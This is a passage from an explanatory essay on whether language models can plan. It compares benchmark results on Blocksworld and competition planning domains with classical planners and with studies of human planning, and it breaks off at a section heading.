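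The group tested this on graph colouring, which means colouring a set of points so that no two connected points share a colour. Exam timetabling is the same problem if the exams are points, the time slots are colours, and any two exams that share a student are connected. Stechly, Marquez and Kambhampati (2023), in *GPT-4 Doesn't Know It's Wrong*, generated 100 graphs with 10 to 17 points each. GPT-4 coloured 16 of them correctly at the first attempt. When it could criticise and revise each answer up to 15 times, only one of its final answers was correct. It had produced correct colourings for 40 of the graphs along the way but didn't identify any of them as correct. In 39 of those cases it reported clashes that didn't exist.

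When an outside program checked the answers, the score rose to about 40%. Whether the program listed every error or only prompted GPT-4 to try again made little difference. The score was also 40% when GPT-4 made fifteen independent guesses and the program picked out any correct one. On this evidence, GPT-4 gained from having more attempts rather than from the criticism.

In their 2024 study of self-verification, Stechly and colleagues used 100 problems from each of four domains:

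| Correct answers | One attempt | GPT-4 checks itself | Program says only right or wrong | Program reports the first error | Program picks from 15 guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 36% | 38% | 28% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 38% | 37% | 40% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 60% | 87% | 68% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 10% | 8% | 9% |

Kambhampati's essay summarises the group's work on self-checking as showing that performance gets worse. This is true of three rows of the results, but in ordinary Blocksworld, the only planning domain with familiar names, self-checking raised the score from 40% to 55%. The Blocksworld row also conflicts with the finding that the content of feedback hardly matters. GPT-4 reached 87% when the program named the first faulty action and the reason it failed, compared with 60% when it learned only that the plan was wrong. It also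 did better than with 15 fresh guesses, so it must have been using the feedback to repair its plans.

These results support a narrower claim than the sceptics drew from them. GPT-4 was too poor a checker to depend on, and it discarded correct answers when the problems were unfamiliar. On familiar problems, it could offer some useful criticism and act on criticism from a reliable source.

### Retrieving a plan or a procedure

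Premise 5 treats retrieval and assembly as the only possibilities. But a model might produce a new plan by retrieving a procedure, such as putting every block on the table and then building the towers, and applying it to an arrangement it has never encountered.

In one PlanBench example, a red block sits on a blue one and a yellow block sits on an orange one, and the goal is to have the orange block on the red. Four actions are enough: unstack the yellow block, put it down, pick up the orange one and stack it on the red. GPT-4 also moved the red block to the table, which was unnecessary but meant that all four blocks were on the table before it started building. One answer proves little, but the procedure of putting every block on the table before building would produce this same detour.

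Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *Chain of Thoughtlessness?*, investigated whether models can pick up a procedure from worked examples. They used 261 very easy problems in which every block starts on the table and the goal is a single tower of 3 to 20 blocks. To solve one, a model only has to read off the order of the tower and stack the blocks from the bottom up. The prompts ranged from no help at all to examples of exactly this task:

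| What the prompt added | GPT-4 | GPT-4 Turbo | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.8% | 19.1% | 10.0% |
| "Let's think step by step" | 5.0% | 21.0% | 10.3% |
| Examples that track the state after each action | 6.9% | 15.3% | 4.6% |
| Examples of a procedure for any Blocksworld problem | 51.3% | 37.1% | 37.1% |
| Examples of a procedure for building one tower from the table | 59.3% | 40.6% | 24.5% |

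In Stechly and colleagues' own tests, the general procedure raised GPT-4's score from about 4% to 51%, and for Claude 3 Opus it worked better than the narrow one. These results don't support their conclusion that only the narrowest examples give close to the full benefit.

The results with taller towers are stronger evidence for the sceptics. The examples showed towers of two and three blocks, and accuracy fell steeply as the towers grew beyond that. Someone who understands how to stack three blocks can stack twenty, since it only takes longer. The obvious explanation for the decline is that small slips add up over a long answer, and the researchers tried to rule this out with arithmetic. They wrote long nested sums in which every intermediate result was a single digit. Only 118 different single steps can occur in such sums, and the five models tested on them got all 118 right. GPT-4 Turbo,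 one of the five, still failed as the sums became longer. This mirrors the division between knowledge and assembly, since the model could do each step but not combine them reliably. The result doesn't quite exclude slips, because a step is easier to perform on its own than in the middle of a long expression, where the model first has to find it.

Sceptics can also reply that following a recipe is not planning by the process criterion either, because it doesn't involve comparing alternatives. This reply doesn't depend on these numbers. If GPT-4 was retrieving procedures, the sceptics were wrong about what it retrieved but could still be right that it wasn't searching.

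### How far does the conclusion reach?

Kambhampati concedes that it is hard to tell whether a system, or a person, is remembering an answer or working it out, and that it gets harder as the "question banks" grow. He gives the example of the job interview question about why manhole covers are round. The first interviewer to ask it may have learned something about a candidate's reasoning, but interviewers now mostly learn who has prepared. He used renaming to get around this difficulty. It makes the retrieval claim testable because, if the claim is right, models will fail once a problem no longer looks familiar.

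Kambhampati's view of further training makes his claim harder to test. Valmeekam and colleagues trained GPT-3 on 1,000 Blocksworld problems with their solutions. It then solved 122 of 600 test problems, up from 6 when the original model was given one example in the prompt. Kambhampati accepts that more training might raise the score further, but says this would only turn planning into retrieval. If low scores and high scores after training are both evidence of retrieval, no score can count against the claim.

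If approximate retrieval means building a continuation word by word from patterns in the training text, then every autoregressive language model does it by construction, even one that uses its intermediate tokens to try out several plans and reject the bad ones. The term is relevant to planning only if it means something narrower, for instance that a model succeeds only when a problem resembles text in its training data. Success on renamed problems, or on problems much larger than any in training, would then be evidence against the claim that models only retrieve plans.

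Sceptics make the reverse complaint about optimists. In their study of self-verification, Stechly and colleagues describe opponents who take a good score as proof that a model generalises but blame a bad one on missing training data or a poorly written prompt. Both complaints are fair, and both sides could answer them by stating in advance which results would change their minds.

Kambhampati also says that finding shortcuts is not reasoning unless the system can establish from first principles that its hunch is correct. No score could show that a system meets this condition. It changes the question from how a model finds its plans to whether it can prove them correct, which belongs to the guarantee criterion.

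Finally, the sceptics draw a conclusion about language models in general from experiments on particular models. Even if GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus both fail, that doesn't show that every language model must. *Planning with Transformers* (2026) reports a limited counterexample. The researchers trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, on written-out computations for Blocksworld problems that start from a single stack. They used 500 random arrangements for each size from 5 to 40 blocks, and the network solved 100% of the test problems. Eight blocks can form 40,320 starting stacks, so the training examples covered only about 1% of them, and the network can't have been looking up stored plans.

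The result shows that a transformer can produce Blocksworld plans reliably, though Kambhampati could reply that training had turned the task into retrieval, and a network trained on one puzzle is far from a general planner. Test scores from 2022 to 2024 cannot establish that language models as a class are unable to plan. For that, sceptics need an argument from how these models work, such as the claim that a system that takes constant time on each token cannot be reasoning.

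## Do people plan without retrieval and rules of thumb?

The sceptics assume that a model that retrieves its plan isn't planning. People are a good test of this assumption because nobody doubts that they can plan. If they too rely on memory and rules of thumb when they plan, finding retrieval in a language model doesn't show that it isn't planning.

### Habit and simulation

Much of the evidence comes from the two-step task, a game that Nathaniel Daw and colleagues introduced in 2011. A player chooses left or right, which brings up one of two coloured screens, then makes a second choice that may win a reward. Each first choice leads to its usual screen 70% of the time and to the other 30%, as *Active inference and the two-step task* explains. The chances of winning drift during the game, so the player has to keep learning.

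Suppose left usually brings up the green screen and right usually brings up the yellow one. This time left brings up yellow, and the player wins. A player acting from habit repeats the choice that just won and goes left again. A player who thinks about where each choice leads goes right to get back to yellow. Daw and colleagues found that people do some of each, which suggests they mix model-free choice with planning by simulation.

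Other researchers have since challenged this reading in opposite ways. Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015), in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, showed in computer simulations that model-free strategies can, under certain conditions, produce choices that look like planning. Hare and Feher da Silva (2020), in *Humans primarily use model-based inference in the two-stage task*, argue that people who plan with a wrong idea of the rules can easily be mistaken for people acting partly from habit. They found that many participants had misunderstood the game, and that those who received more detailed instructions showed little or no habit. In an earlier report of this work, *Model-free or muddled models in the two-stage task?*, Feher da Silva and Hare (2018) gave 21 people a version about a magic carpet and 24 people one about a spaceship, with a story that explained the rare outcomes. *Conflict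 and competition between model-based and model-free control* also points out that players of the original game had little to gain from planning.

The original mixture may therefore be partly due to poor instructions and weak incentives. Psychologists designed this game to distinguish habit from simulation, and they still disagree about which one people are using. So a score on a set of planning problems is unlikely to settle the same question about a language model.

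### Looking part of the way ahead

Habit and simulation can also work together within one decision, as in the plan-until-habit strategy of simulating a few steps and then trusting memory. Keramati, Smittenaar and colleagues (2016), in *Adaptive integration of habits into depth-limited planning defines a habitual-goal–directed spectrum*, write the value of a choice as

*r*₀ + γ*r*₁ + … + γᵏ⁻¹*r*ₖ₋₁ + γᵏ*Q*_habit,

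where the *r* terms are the rewards the person foresees over the next *k* steps, γ is a number up to 1 that makes later rewards count for less, and *Q*_habit is a remembered estimate of what usually follows. If *k* is zero, the person is acting purely from habit. As *k* grows, habit matters less and less.

To find out which *k* people use, Keramati and colleagues lengthened the two-step task. Two choices now led to one of four final places, only one of which held a reward, and the reward moved every few rounds. The three strategies recommend different first choices after a win:

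| How the two moves turned out before the win | Habit alone | One step ahead, then habit | Full look-ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual, usual | Repeat | Repeat | Repeat |
| Usual, rare | Repeat | Repeat | Switch |
| Rare, usual | Repeat | Switch | Switch |
| Rare, rare | Repeat | Switch | Repeat |

Fifteen people had two seconds for each response and another fifteen had 0.7 seconds. Over about 400 rounds, a blend of full look-ahead and the one-step strategy, with no contribution from habit alone, best explained the first choices of both groups. The hurried group relied more on the one-step strategy. Misunderstandings could distort these results too, but they could explain the difference between the groups only if they were more common in the hurried group.

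### Giving up on a line of thought

People also save effort by pruning, which means abandoning a possible course of action before thinking it through. Chess programs such as Deep Blue stop examining a move only once they have proved it worse than another they have already examined. People seem to prune much less carefully.

In *Bonsai Trees in Your Head*, Huys, Eshel and colleagues (2012) had 46 volunteers use two keys to move between six boxes on a screen. Each move brought a known gain or loss, and the goal was to finish with as much money as possible. The volunteers had to make between two and eight moves, so they had between 4 and 256 sequences to choose from. On half the trials, they had to commit to the whole sequence before making the first move.

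The largest gain was always 140, while the largest loss was 140, 100 or 70, depending on the group. In the 140 group, volunteers could ignore everything beyond a large loss and still find a best route, because at least one always avoided the loss. In the other two groups, the best route sometimes went through the loss to a bigger gain behind it. Volunteers in all three groups tended to stop considering a sequence when it reached a large loss, and they did this about as much in the groups where it could make them miss the best route as in the 140 group. The researchers estimated that 40 of the 46 volunteers were more likely to stop thinking ahead after a large loss than elsewhere.

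The volunteers also made mistakes by relying on memory. Going to one box usually led to the largest gain, but only if they had another move afterward. When they had only one move left, going there lost 20, while the alternative gained 20. They still went there about 40% of the time.

These people are still best described as planning by search, with rules of thumb and memories distorting the search. A model that assumed they examined every sequence to the end predicted 77% of their choices. Adding the pruning and the pull of previously rewarding boxes to the model raised this to 91%.

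### Patterns and search in board games

This argument has centred on chess players since 1946, when the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot asked players to think aloud while they chose a move. Kuperwajs and colleagues recount that these reports revealed no difference between stronger and weaker players. When de Groot then asked players to memorise positions and reconstruct them, the stronger players placed more pieces correctly. In 1973, William Chase and Herbert Simon added scrambled positions, many of them impossible in a real game, and found that players reconstructed the genuine positions better. They suggested that players remember a position as a set of small familiar patterns, or chunks.

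The scrambled boards resemble the sceptics' renaming experiments, since both remove what is familiar to test how much ability remains. But Chase and Simon were testing memory, so we can't infer from their result how well the same players would have chosen a move on a scrambled board.

Later experiments suggested that expertise depends on search. Researchers made people play under time pressure or while counting backwards, which should interfere with looking ahead but not with pattern recognition, and experts' play suffered more than novices'. Other studies found no difference between experts and novices in how they search. One compromise is that players go from novice to expert by searching better, then from expert to grandmaster by recognizing patterns better.

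Chess is too complicated for anyone to have modelled a player's thinking in detail, so *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues, 2023) uses a simpler game. Two players take turns placing pieces on a 4-by-9 board, and each tries to get four in a row. The game still has about 12 quadrillion positions. The paper's model of a player combines a heuristic that counts promising patterns on the board, a search that follows the most promising moves, and a tendency to overlook patterns at random. It predicted about 41% of the moves of 40 people, far better than chance. Removing any one of the three parts made its predictions worse, which suggests that people use both patterns and look-ahead to choose a single move.

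Another 30 people played five sessions against the computer and gained about 90 points on the Elo scale, the rating system used in chess. The researchers attribute 36 of these points to deeper planning and 46 to fewer oversights. The players' heuristics did not improve. Among 1,000 users of a mobile version, who started with worse heuristics, practice improved the heuristics as well as deepening planning and reducing oversights.

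In both settings, van Opheusden and colleagues inferred how far ahead players planned by fitting their model to the players' moves. Their estimate of four to six moves is higher than what players reported, and the later moves in such a plan are only loosely worked out. When players had 20 seconds per move instead of 5, they searched deeper but played no better, perhaps because they also overlooked more patterns.

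### Starting from a remembered plan

People can retrieve most of a plan from memory, as well as patterns and estimates of value. The psychologist Gary Klein interviewed fire commanders in the 1980s and found that they rarely compared options side by side. Instead, they usually made what he called recognition-primed decisions, in which an experienced commander recognises the type of situation and thinks of a typical response. The commander imagines carrying it out, then uses it if it seems to work, changes it if it nearly works, and otherwise thinks of another.

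In *Sources of Power* (1998), Klein describes an officer who had to rescue a woman from the metal supports of a road sign. He thought of one type of harness, imagined fitting it, and saw that it wouldn't work in her position. He rejected a second for similar reasons before settling on a ladder belt. He was searching, because he considered several options and predicted the result of each, even though every option came from memory.

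Planning researchers have built programs on the same principle, which they call case-based planning. Kristian Hammond's CHEF, which he described in 1986, invented Szechwan dishes by reusing old recipes. A request for stir-fried beef and broccoli went through five steps:

1. CHEF retrieved the stored recipe that best matched the request, which was beef with green beans.
2. It adapted the recipe by replacing the beans with broccoli and adding a step to chop it.
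3. It tested the new recipe in a simulation, which predicted soggy broccoli.
4. It repaired the recipe. Tracing the cause of the failure, it found that the beef released liquid into the pan where the broccoli was frying. From a stock of general repairs it chose to split the step in two, so that the beef and broccoli fried separately.
5. It stored the repaired recipe together with the problem that the recipe avoids. Given a later request for chicken and snow peas, it could anticipate soggy vegetables and start from the beef and broccoli recipe.

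Kambhampati has worked in this tradition himself. In 1992, he and James Hendler published a theory of how to modify and reuse plans. He is therefore unlikely to think that starting from a retrieved plan rules out planning, and his objection is better understood as being about what happens after retrieval.

### The parity argument

These findings give defenders of language models a simple argument:

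1. People retrieve remembered plans and values, and they use crude rules to decide which possibilities to ignore.
2. People plan.
3. So a system can retrieve and prune and still be planning.

The argument is sound, and it refutes the last step of the sceptics' case, that if a model retrieved something, it did not plan. But it gives no reason to think that any language model does plan, because a system can retrieve plans without making any, as a recipe website does.

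Sceptics can reply that people and case-based planners do more than retrieve a remembered plan. They also change it to fit the new situation and check whether it will work. Without steps 3 and 4, CHEF's recipe would have produced soggy broccoli. In one experiment, Valmeekam and colleagues used LPG, a classical planner, to correct a draft plan from GPT-4. They compare GPT-4 to the part of a case-based planner that retrieves an old plan, and LPG to the part that adapts it.

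People can also fall back on slow simulation when they remember nothing suitable, and they seem to have some sense of when this is worthwhile. Kuperwajs and colleagues describe an analysis of 12.5 million online chess games in which players, especially the strongest, thought longer in positions where thinking ahead helped more. In *When models matter*, Held, Lesage and colleagues (2025) similarly conclude that the demands of the environment guide whether people rely on past rewards or plan ahead.

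How well this reply works against a model depends on whether the model can adapt and check its plans. GPT-4 could sometimes repair a plan in ordinary Blocksworld if a validator told it the first error, but it was poor at finding errors itself. One of Valmeekam and colleagues' transcripts shows how badly a repair could go when the actions were renamed. In ordinary terms, block A was on B, D was on C, and the goal was to have C on A. Four actions are enough: unstack D, put it down, pick up C and stack it on A. GPT-4 produced six plans, and the validator, VAL, rejected each one and named the unmet precondition. The sixth plan ended with the four correct actions, but it failed because its first four had needlessly moved A to the table and put B on it. GPT-4 could have fixed the plan by deleting those first four actions, but it declared the goal impossible and kept repeating this until it ran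 out of attempts.

A more precise complaint than "it only retrieves" is that when a retrieved plan fails, a model can't repair it or work from the rules instead. One transcript of a 2023 model illustrates this problem but proves little. Researchers can test each new model for it, and the results may differ.

### Fifty people and a set of blocks

The human side of the comparison needs testing too. The 50 people who tried Valmeekam and colleagues' Blocksworld problems worked online. They had the same description of the rules as the models, along with a solved example. The instructions recommended pen and paper, and a valid plan earned a bonus. Participants first wrote a plan in their own words, then translated it by picking actions from a list. The researchers also checked the original plans for translation mistakes.

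Of the 50 people, 39 (78%) produced a valid plan, and 35 of those plans were as short as possible, although nobody had asked for that. GPT-4, also given one example, solved 34% of the full set. The conditions weren't quite equal, since GPT-4 usually had to write its plan straight away. But letting it track the state after every action, the closest it had to pen and paper, barely changed its score on these problems. Planners can also be unreliable, since the other 11 people failed on a problem with at most five blocks.

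A second experiment gives some evidence that people check the plans they receive. Forty-eight people saw a plan suggested by GPT-4, while 49 worked without help. The suggestions made no significant difference to accuracy, time or mental effort. Many of the suggested plans were probably wrong, given GPT-4's usual score, but only three people accepted a wrong one, and two of those three submitted it as their own plan.

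However, Valmeekam and colleagues report human results only for ordinary Blocksworld, not for the renamed version on which the sceptics' case against the models depends. With enough time and paper, many people could probably apply the unfamiliar rules one line at a time, but they would surely be slower and might make many more mistakes. If their success rate also fell sharply, such a drop could no longer count as a sign that a system doesn't plan. If it stayed near 78%, the sceptics would have much better evidence that people can do something GPT-4 could not.

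## How well do reasoning models solve planning problems?

The models in the renaming experiments mostly had to write their plans straight away. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, and a smaller version called o1-mini. Within about a week, Kambhampati's group tested both on the Blocksworld problems that GPT-4 had failed on.

### The first tests of o1

Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024), in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, gave the new models 600 problems with three to five blocks. ("LRM" stands for large reasoning model.) They compared the results with those of ordinary language models, of which Meta's Llama 3.1 405B did best, and with those of the classical planner Fast Downward:

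| Problems solved out of 600, no example | Llama 3.1 405B | o1-mini | o1-preview | Fast Downward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary names | 376 | 340 | 587 | 600 |
| Misleading names | 5 | 115 | 317 | 600 |
| Random names | – | – | 224 | 600 |

Earlier models had solved almost none of the problems with misleading or random names. o1-preview solved more than half of those with misleading names (317) and over a third of those with random names (224). But it solved 270 fewer problems with misleading names than with the original ones, while Fast Downward solved just as many. The further drop with random names may not be due to the names alone, because that version also replaced the English description of the rules with PDDL.

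o1-preview did much worse on longer problems. The original 600 need at most 16 steps. On 110 larger ones, with 6 to 20 blocks, ordinary names and shortest plans of 20 to 40 steps, it solved only 26, most of which needed fewer than 28 steps. The number of intermediate tokens it wrote also stopped rising as problems grew longer. Valmeekam and colleagues suspect that OpenAI had capped it in this early version, which would have held the score down.

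The researchers also made 100 problems unsolvable by adding an impossible requirement to the goal. o1-preview recognised 27 of them, gave an empty answer to 19, and wrote a full plan for the other 54. When the problems used random names, it recognised only 16, and it wrongly declared 11.5% of the solvable problems impossible. Earlier models had almost never called any problem impossible, so this was progress, but users still couldn't rely on o1-preview to tell them whether a problem was solvable.

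o1-preview also cost more than GPT-4, at $42.12 per hundred problems compared with $1.80. It took 40 seconds on average to solve each ordinary problem, while Fast Downward took about a quarter of a second on a personal computer. The journal version, *A Systematic Evaluation of the Planning and Scheduling Abilities* (Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues, 2025), adds a case study in which other ways of spending the same money on extra computation did just as well. A separate pilot study, *On the Planning Abilities of OpenAI's O1 Models* (Wang and colleagues, 2024), found that o1-preview beat GPT-4 but often included redundant actions in its plans.

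### A contest with the best planners

o1-preview solved nearly all five-block Blocksworld problems, so researchers needed harder ones to compare the best models with planners. Corrêa and colleagues generated 360 new problems, 45 in each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition. The largest Blocksworld problem has 477 blocks, and some plans have more than 1,000 steps. Each model received the PDDL files, two solved examples from other domains and a checklist of common mistakes. It had one attempt per problem and no tools.

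The researchers compared the models with three classical planners. LAMA is the usual baseline in studies of this kind. DecStar won the Agile track of the 2023 competition, and Scorpion Maidu won the Satisficing track.

| Problems solved out of 45 | LAMA | DecStar | Scorpion Maidu | GPT-5 | GPT-5, random names | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro, random names |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld (restack blocks) | 28 | 26 | 29 | 21 | 12 | 34 | 31 |
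| Childsnack (make and serve sandwiches to children, some with allergies) | 18 | 31 | 23 | 38 | 33 | 44 | 40 |
| Floortile (robots paint a floor pattern) | 10 | 10 | 21 | 10 | 3 | 25 | 18 |
| Miconic (a lift carries passengers) | 45 | 45 | 45 | 35 | 28 | 36 | 35 |
| Rovers (planetary rovers collect samples and send data) | 34 | 28 | 31 | 14 | 10 | 16 | 15 |
| Sokoban (push boxes onto targets) | 21 | 17 | 22 | 15 | 7 | 15 | 14 |
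| Spanner (collect spanners, tighten nuts) | 15 | 38 | 30 | 45 | 38 | 45 | 44 |
| Transport (vehicles deliver packages) | 33 | 32 | 33 | 27 | 21 | 30 | 34 |
| **Total out of 360** | **204** | **227** | **234** | **205** | **152** | **245** | **231** |

The progress between generations is striking. GPT-3.5 solved none of these problems and GPT-4.1 solved 20, against 205 for GPT-5.

The models do best in domains where repeating one routine solves every problem. The clearest case is Spanner, where each spanner can be used only once. GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both solved all 45 Spanner problems, while LAMA solved only 15, probably because its heuristic is misleading there. Like FF, LAMA estimates the distance to the goal partly by ignoring that actions can make facts false, and under that simplification one spanner can tighten every nut. Collecting more spanners therefore does little to lower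 LAMA's estimate, so its plan may send the worker to the gate with too few, and the worker can't go back for more. Childsnack is also repetitive, and Gemini solved 44 of its problems while DecStar solved 31.

Sokoban has no such routine, because every level is different. Scorpion Maidu solved 22 levels and Gemini solved 15. The planners' clearest win is in Rovers, where a plan has to coordinate up to 29 vehicles. LAMA solved more than twice as many problems there as Gemini.

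Finding a valid plan is easy in Miconic, because a lift can always collect one passenger, deliver that passenger and go back for the next. All three planners solved every problem, but Gemini missed nine. The largest problem has 470 passengers, and LAMA's longest plan has 1,438 steps, so Gemini probably made mistakes while writing out a long answer rather than failing to see how to solve the problem. Still, GPT-5 produced a valid Miconic plan of 1,729 steps, and the models found several plans of more than 200 steps.

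Gemini beat Scorpion Maidu in four domains and lost in the other four. Its overall lead of 11 problems depends on the choice of domains. Without Childsnack, Scorpion Maidu would lead 211 to 201. Running all three planners on every problem would solve at least 253, the sum of the best planner's score in each domain. The same sum for all the language models in the study is 247. These results support the claim in the paper's title that the models rival the planners, but they are weak evidence that the models are better.

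### Did Gemini recognise the disguised domains?

Every model still solves fewer problems when the names are random, but the newest ones lose a much smaller share. GPT-4.1 fell from 20 solved problems to none, DeepSeek-R1 from 157 to 93, and GPT-5 from 205 to 152. Gemini 3.1 Pro fell only from 245 to 231, though it wrote far more intermediate tokens to achieve this.

Gemini may have recognised familiar puzzles despite the random strings used to disguise them. If it recognised Sokoban, for example, it could draw on what it had already learned about Sokoban. Corrêa and colleagues looked for signs of this in Gemini's intermediate tokens and found that it consistently identified Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport, but never Childsnack, Miconic, Rovers or Spanner.

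With random names, Gemini solved seven fewer problems both in the four domains it identified (from 104 to 97) and in the four it didn't (from 141 to 134). If its success depended on identifying the domain, the drop should have been larger in the domains it didn't identify.

Seven is a net figure, and some of it is chance because each problem was attempted only once. Gemini solved four more Transport problems with random names than with ordinary ones, even though random names should not help. A model may also use a remembered method without naming the domain it came from. Still, the comparison is hard to reconcile with the view that the model finds plans by recognising familiar problems.

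The problems were new, so Gemini can't have remembered their plans, but it may have remembered methods for solving them. In Blocksworld, it often used the familiar method of putting every block on the table first. In a domain it didn't recognise, if it used a remembered method at all, it had to work out from the stated rules which one would fit. GPT-4 showed almost no sign of being able to do that in 2023. The scores don't show whether Gemini compared several courses of action.

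### How fair was the contest?

The planners ran on a single processor core with 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory per problem. When they solved a problem, they typically did so in seconds. DeepSeek-R1 needs more than 1,000 GiB of memory on specialised chips, and Corrêa and colleagues estimate that the models use orders of magnitude more energy than the planners. With more time and memory, the planners would have solved some more problems, but probably not many, because search effort grows steeply with problem size.

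The comparison was also limited to satisficing planning. Corrêa and colleagues say that classical planners keep a decisive advantage at finding a shortest plan. Gemini failed on 115 of the 360 problems, and a user would need a validator to spot the bad plans. The number of plans found also doesn't show whether a model would recognise an unsolvable problem, a test on which o1-preview did badly.

None of this undermines the central result, because the sceptics had claimed that language models couldn't solve such problems by themselves at all. But it matters a great deal to anyone choosing planning software for a warehouse.

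### The Tower of Hanoi

In June 2025, between these two evaluations, researchers at Apple published a much more pessimistic study. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025) tested reasoning models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, on four puzzles whose size the researchers could increase step by step. The best known is the Tower of Hanoi, which has three pegs and a stack of disks on the first, with the largest at the bottom. The solver must move the whole stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one.

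The number of moves grows very quickly. To free the largest of *n* disks, the solver has to move the other *n* − 1 to the spare peg, then move the largest disk, then bring the *n* − 1 back on top of it. If *M*(*n*) is the smallest number of moves,

*M*(*n*) = 2*M*(*n* − 1) + 1, with *M*(1) = 1,

which gives *M*(*n*) = 2ⁿ − 1. Three disks take 7 moves, eight take 255, ten take 1,023 and fifteen take 32,767.

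On all four puzzles, accuracy fell to nearly zero beyond some size. In the Tower of Hanoi, the drop began at seven or eight disks. Near that point, the models also began to write fewer intermediate tokens, although they were well below their token limit. Putting the solution procedure in the prompt, so that a model only had to carry it out, did not help.

The study drew a quick reply from Alex Lawsen, who credits Claude Opus, a language model, with most of the writing. Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, made three main objections:

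- A move takes about 10 tokens to write. Thirteen disks therefore need about 82,000 tokens and fourteen about 164,000, but the models could write at most 64,000 or 100,000, depending on the model. None could have written out the full solution for the tallest towers.
- In River Crossing, another of the puzzles, pairs of actors and agents cross a river by boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own is there too. With six or more pairs and a boat for three, the puzzle has no solution. The study nevertheless counted these cases as failures. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) makes the same criticism.
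- When Lawsen asked for a short computer program that prints the solution for fifteen disks, several models nearly always got it right. He ran too few trials to give precise figures.

The first two objections were correct, and the Apple researchers dropped towers of more than twelve disks and crossings with six or more pairs from a revised version of the paper. But neither objection explains the collapse. Lawsen himself estimates that eight disks need only about 2,550 tokens. He accepts that models fail long before they reach the token limit and suggests that they stop early to keep their answers short, citing a transcript in which a model's output gives this reason.

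Some models may cut their answers short, but Shojaee and colleagues found mistakes much earlier in the answers. In the Tower of Hanoi with eight disks, the first wrong move typically came around move 40 of 255, an error that shortening the answer can't explain. In River Crossing, the models mostly failed with three or more pairs, although the three-pair puzzle takes only 11 moves to solve. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) repeated the Tower of Hanoi test with a limit of 30,000 tokens. No model reached the limit, and the paper concludes that lack of room was not the main problem.

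Small random slips don't fully explain the collapse either. If a model makes its first mistake at move 40 on average, it goes wrong on about one move in 40. At that rate it would finish a five-disk puzzle, which takes 31 moves, less than half the time. Yet Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved five-disk puzzles almost every time. Its first mistake came before move 50 with twelve disks but after move 100 with ten. Something about the larger puzzles made each move less reliable, even near the start.

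The Tower of Hanoi is a poor test of planning because anyone who knows the procedure never has to choose between moves. Asking for a long list of moves mostly tests whether a model can follow instructions for a long time without losing its place. Lawsen's test is also a poor test of planning, because the program is a standard textbook exercise that a model could write from memory.

River Crossing is a more informative test than the Tower of Hanoi because the solver has to find a safe order of crossings. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could make 31 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi, but in River Crossing with three pairs it usually broke a rule around the fourth crossing. The Apple researchers suggest that larger River Crossing puzzles are rarer on the web, so the models had seen fewer of them in training. The result is what sceptics would predict, and it is good evidence that the reasoning models of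 early 2025 relied heavily on having seen similar puzzles, but those models are well behind Gemini 3.1 Pro.

### Is there a limit of about 25 moves?

In a more recent study, *SokoBench*, Monti, Nicolini and colleagues (2026) report that reasoning models perform steadily worse as Sokoban puzzles require more than about 25 moves. They interpret this as a basic constraint on the models' ability to plan forward. Such a constraint is hard to reconcile with GPT-5's plan of 1,729 steps.

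Monti and colleagues tested DeepSeek-R1, GPT-5-mini and GPT-oss 120B on puzzles drawn with keyboard characters. Each puzzle is a straight corridor one square wide, with the player at one end, the target at the other and a single box between them. The only sensible plan is to walk towards the target, pushing the box. The corridors came in 20 lengths from 5 to 100 squares, each turned in four directions, and each model had eight attempts at each of the 80 maps. An answer counted only if it matched the correct sequence of moves exactly, so a single extra move made it wrong.

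Getting through a corridor requires counting squares but no decisions. Language models are often bad at counting long rows of identical characters, and Monti and colleagues think this is the main cause of the failures. They point out that if a model miscounts with probability *p* at each square, it gets a corridor of length ℓ right with probability of about (1 − *p*)^ℓ. If *p* is 2%, that is 60% for 25 squares but only 13% for 100. Models also fell into loops on long corridors, repeating the same step until they ran out of tokens.

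A follow-up experiment supports the same conclusion. GPT-5-mini described each corridor in PDDL and passed it to a classical planner, which improved its results only modestly. The planner nearly always returned a plan, but often for a corridor of the wrong length. These errors came from misreading the map, so better planning could not have corrected them.

This also explains how the models could do so much better in Corrêa and colleagues' tests. A PDDL file names every square and block, so a model can refer to a square without counting its way there. The corridor results suggest that models have trouble with drawn maps, but they don't show that models can't look more than 25 moves ahead.

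o1-preview's trouble with longer Blocksworld problems is better evidence of a limit, because those required some thought as well as accurate bookkeeping. Even there, the limit belonged to one model. Corrêa and colleagues used many problems far larger than 20 blocks, and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 34 of their 45 Blocksworld problems, which is more than any of the classical planners managed.

### An unfamiliar kind of problem

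High scores on competition domains don't guarantee success on other planning problems. *MindTopo* (2026) tests models on problems about how things are connected, ordered, enclosed or knotted, and scores planning tasks separately from other reasoning tasks.

| Average score | Reasoning tasks | Planning tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 59.54% | 49.80% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 24.29% | 19.80% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19.17% | 4.20% |

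Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was competitive with competition-winning planners, scored about 4% on the planning tasks here. This must be partly because it didn't understand these spaces well, since it also did poorly on the reasoning tasks. But Gemini lost a much larger share of its reasoning score when it had to plan than the two newer OpenAI models did, which kept more than 80% of theirs. Even GPT-6 Astra, the best model tested, averaged just under 50% on the planning tasks.

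## How did sceptics and optimists respond to the reasoning models?

The reasoning models did well enough on renamed problems that sceptics and optimists both had to restate their views. Some changed their predictions about what language models would be able to do. Others accepted the new scores but argued that planning requires something the scores don't show.

### Who changed their mind, and about what?

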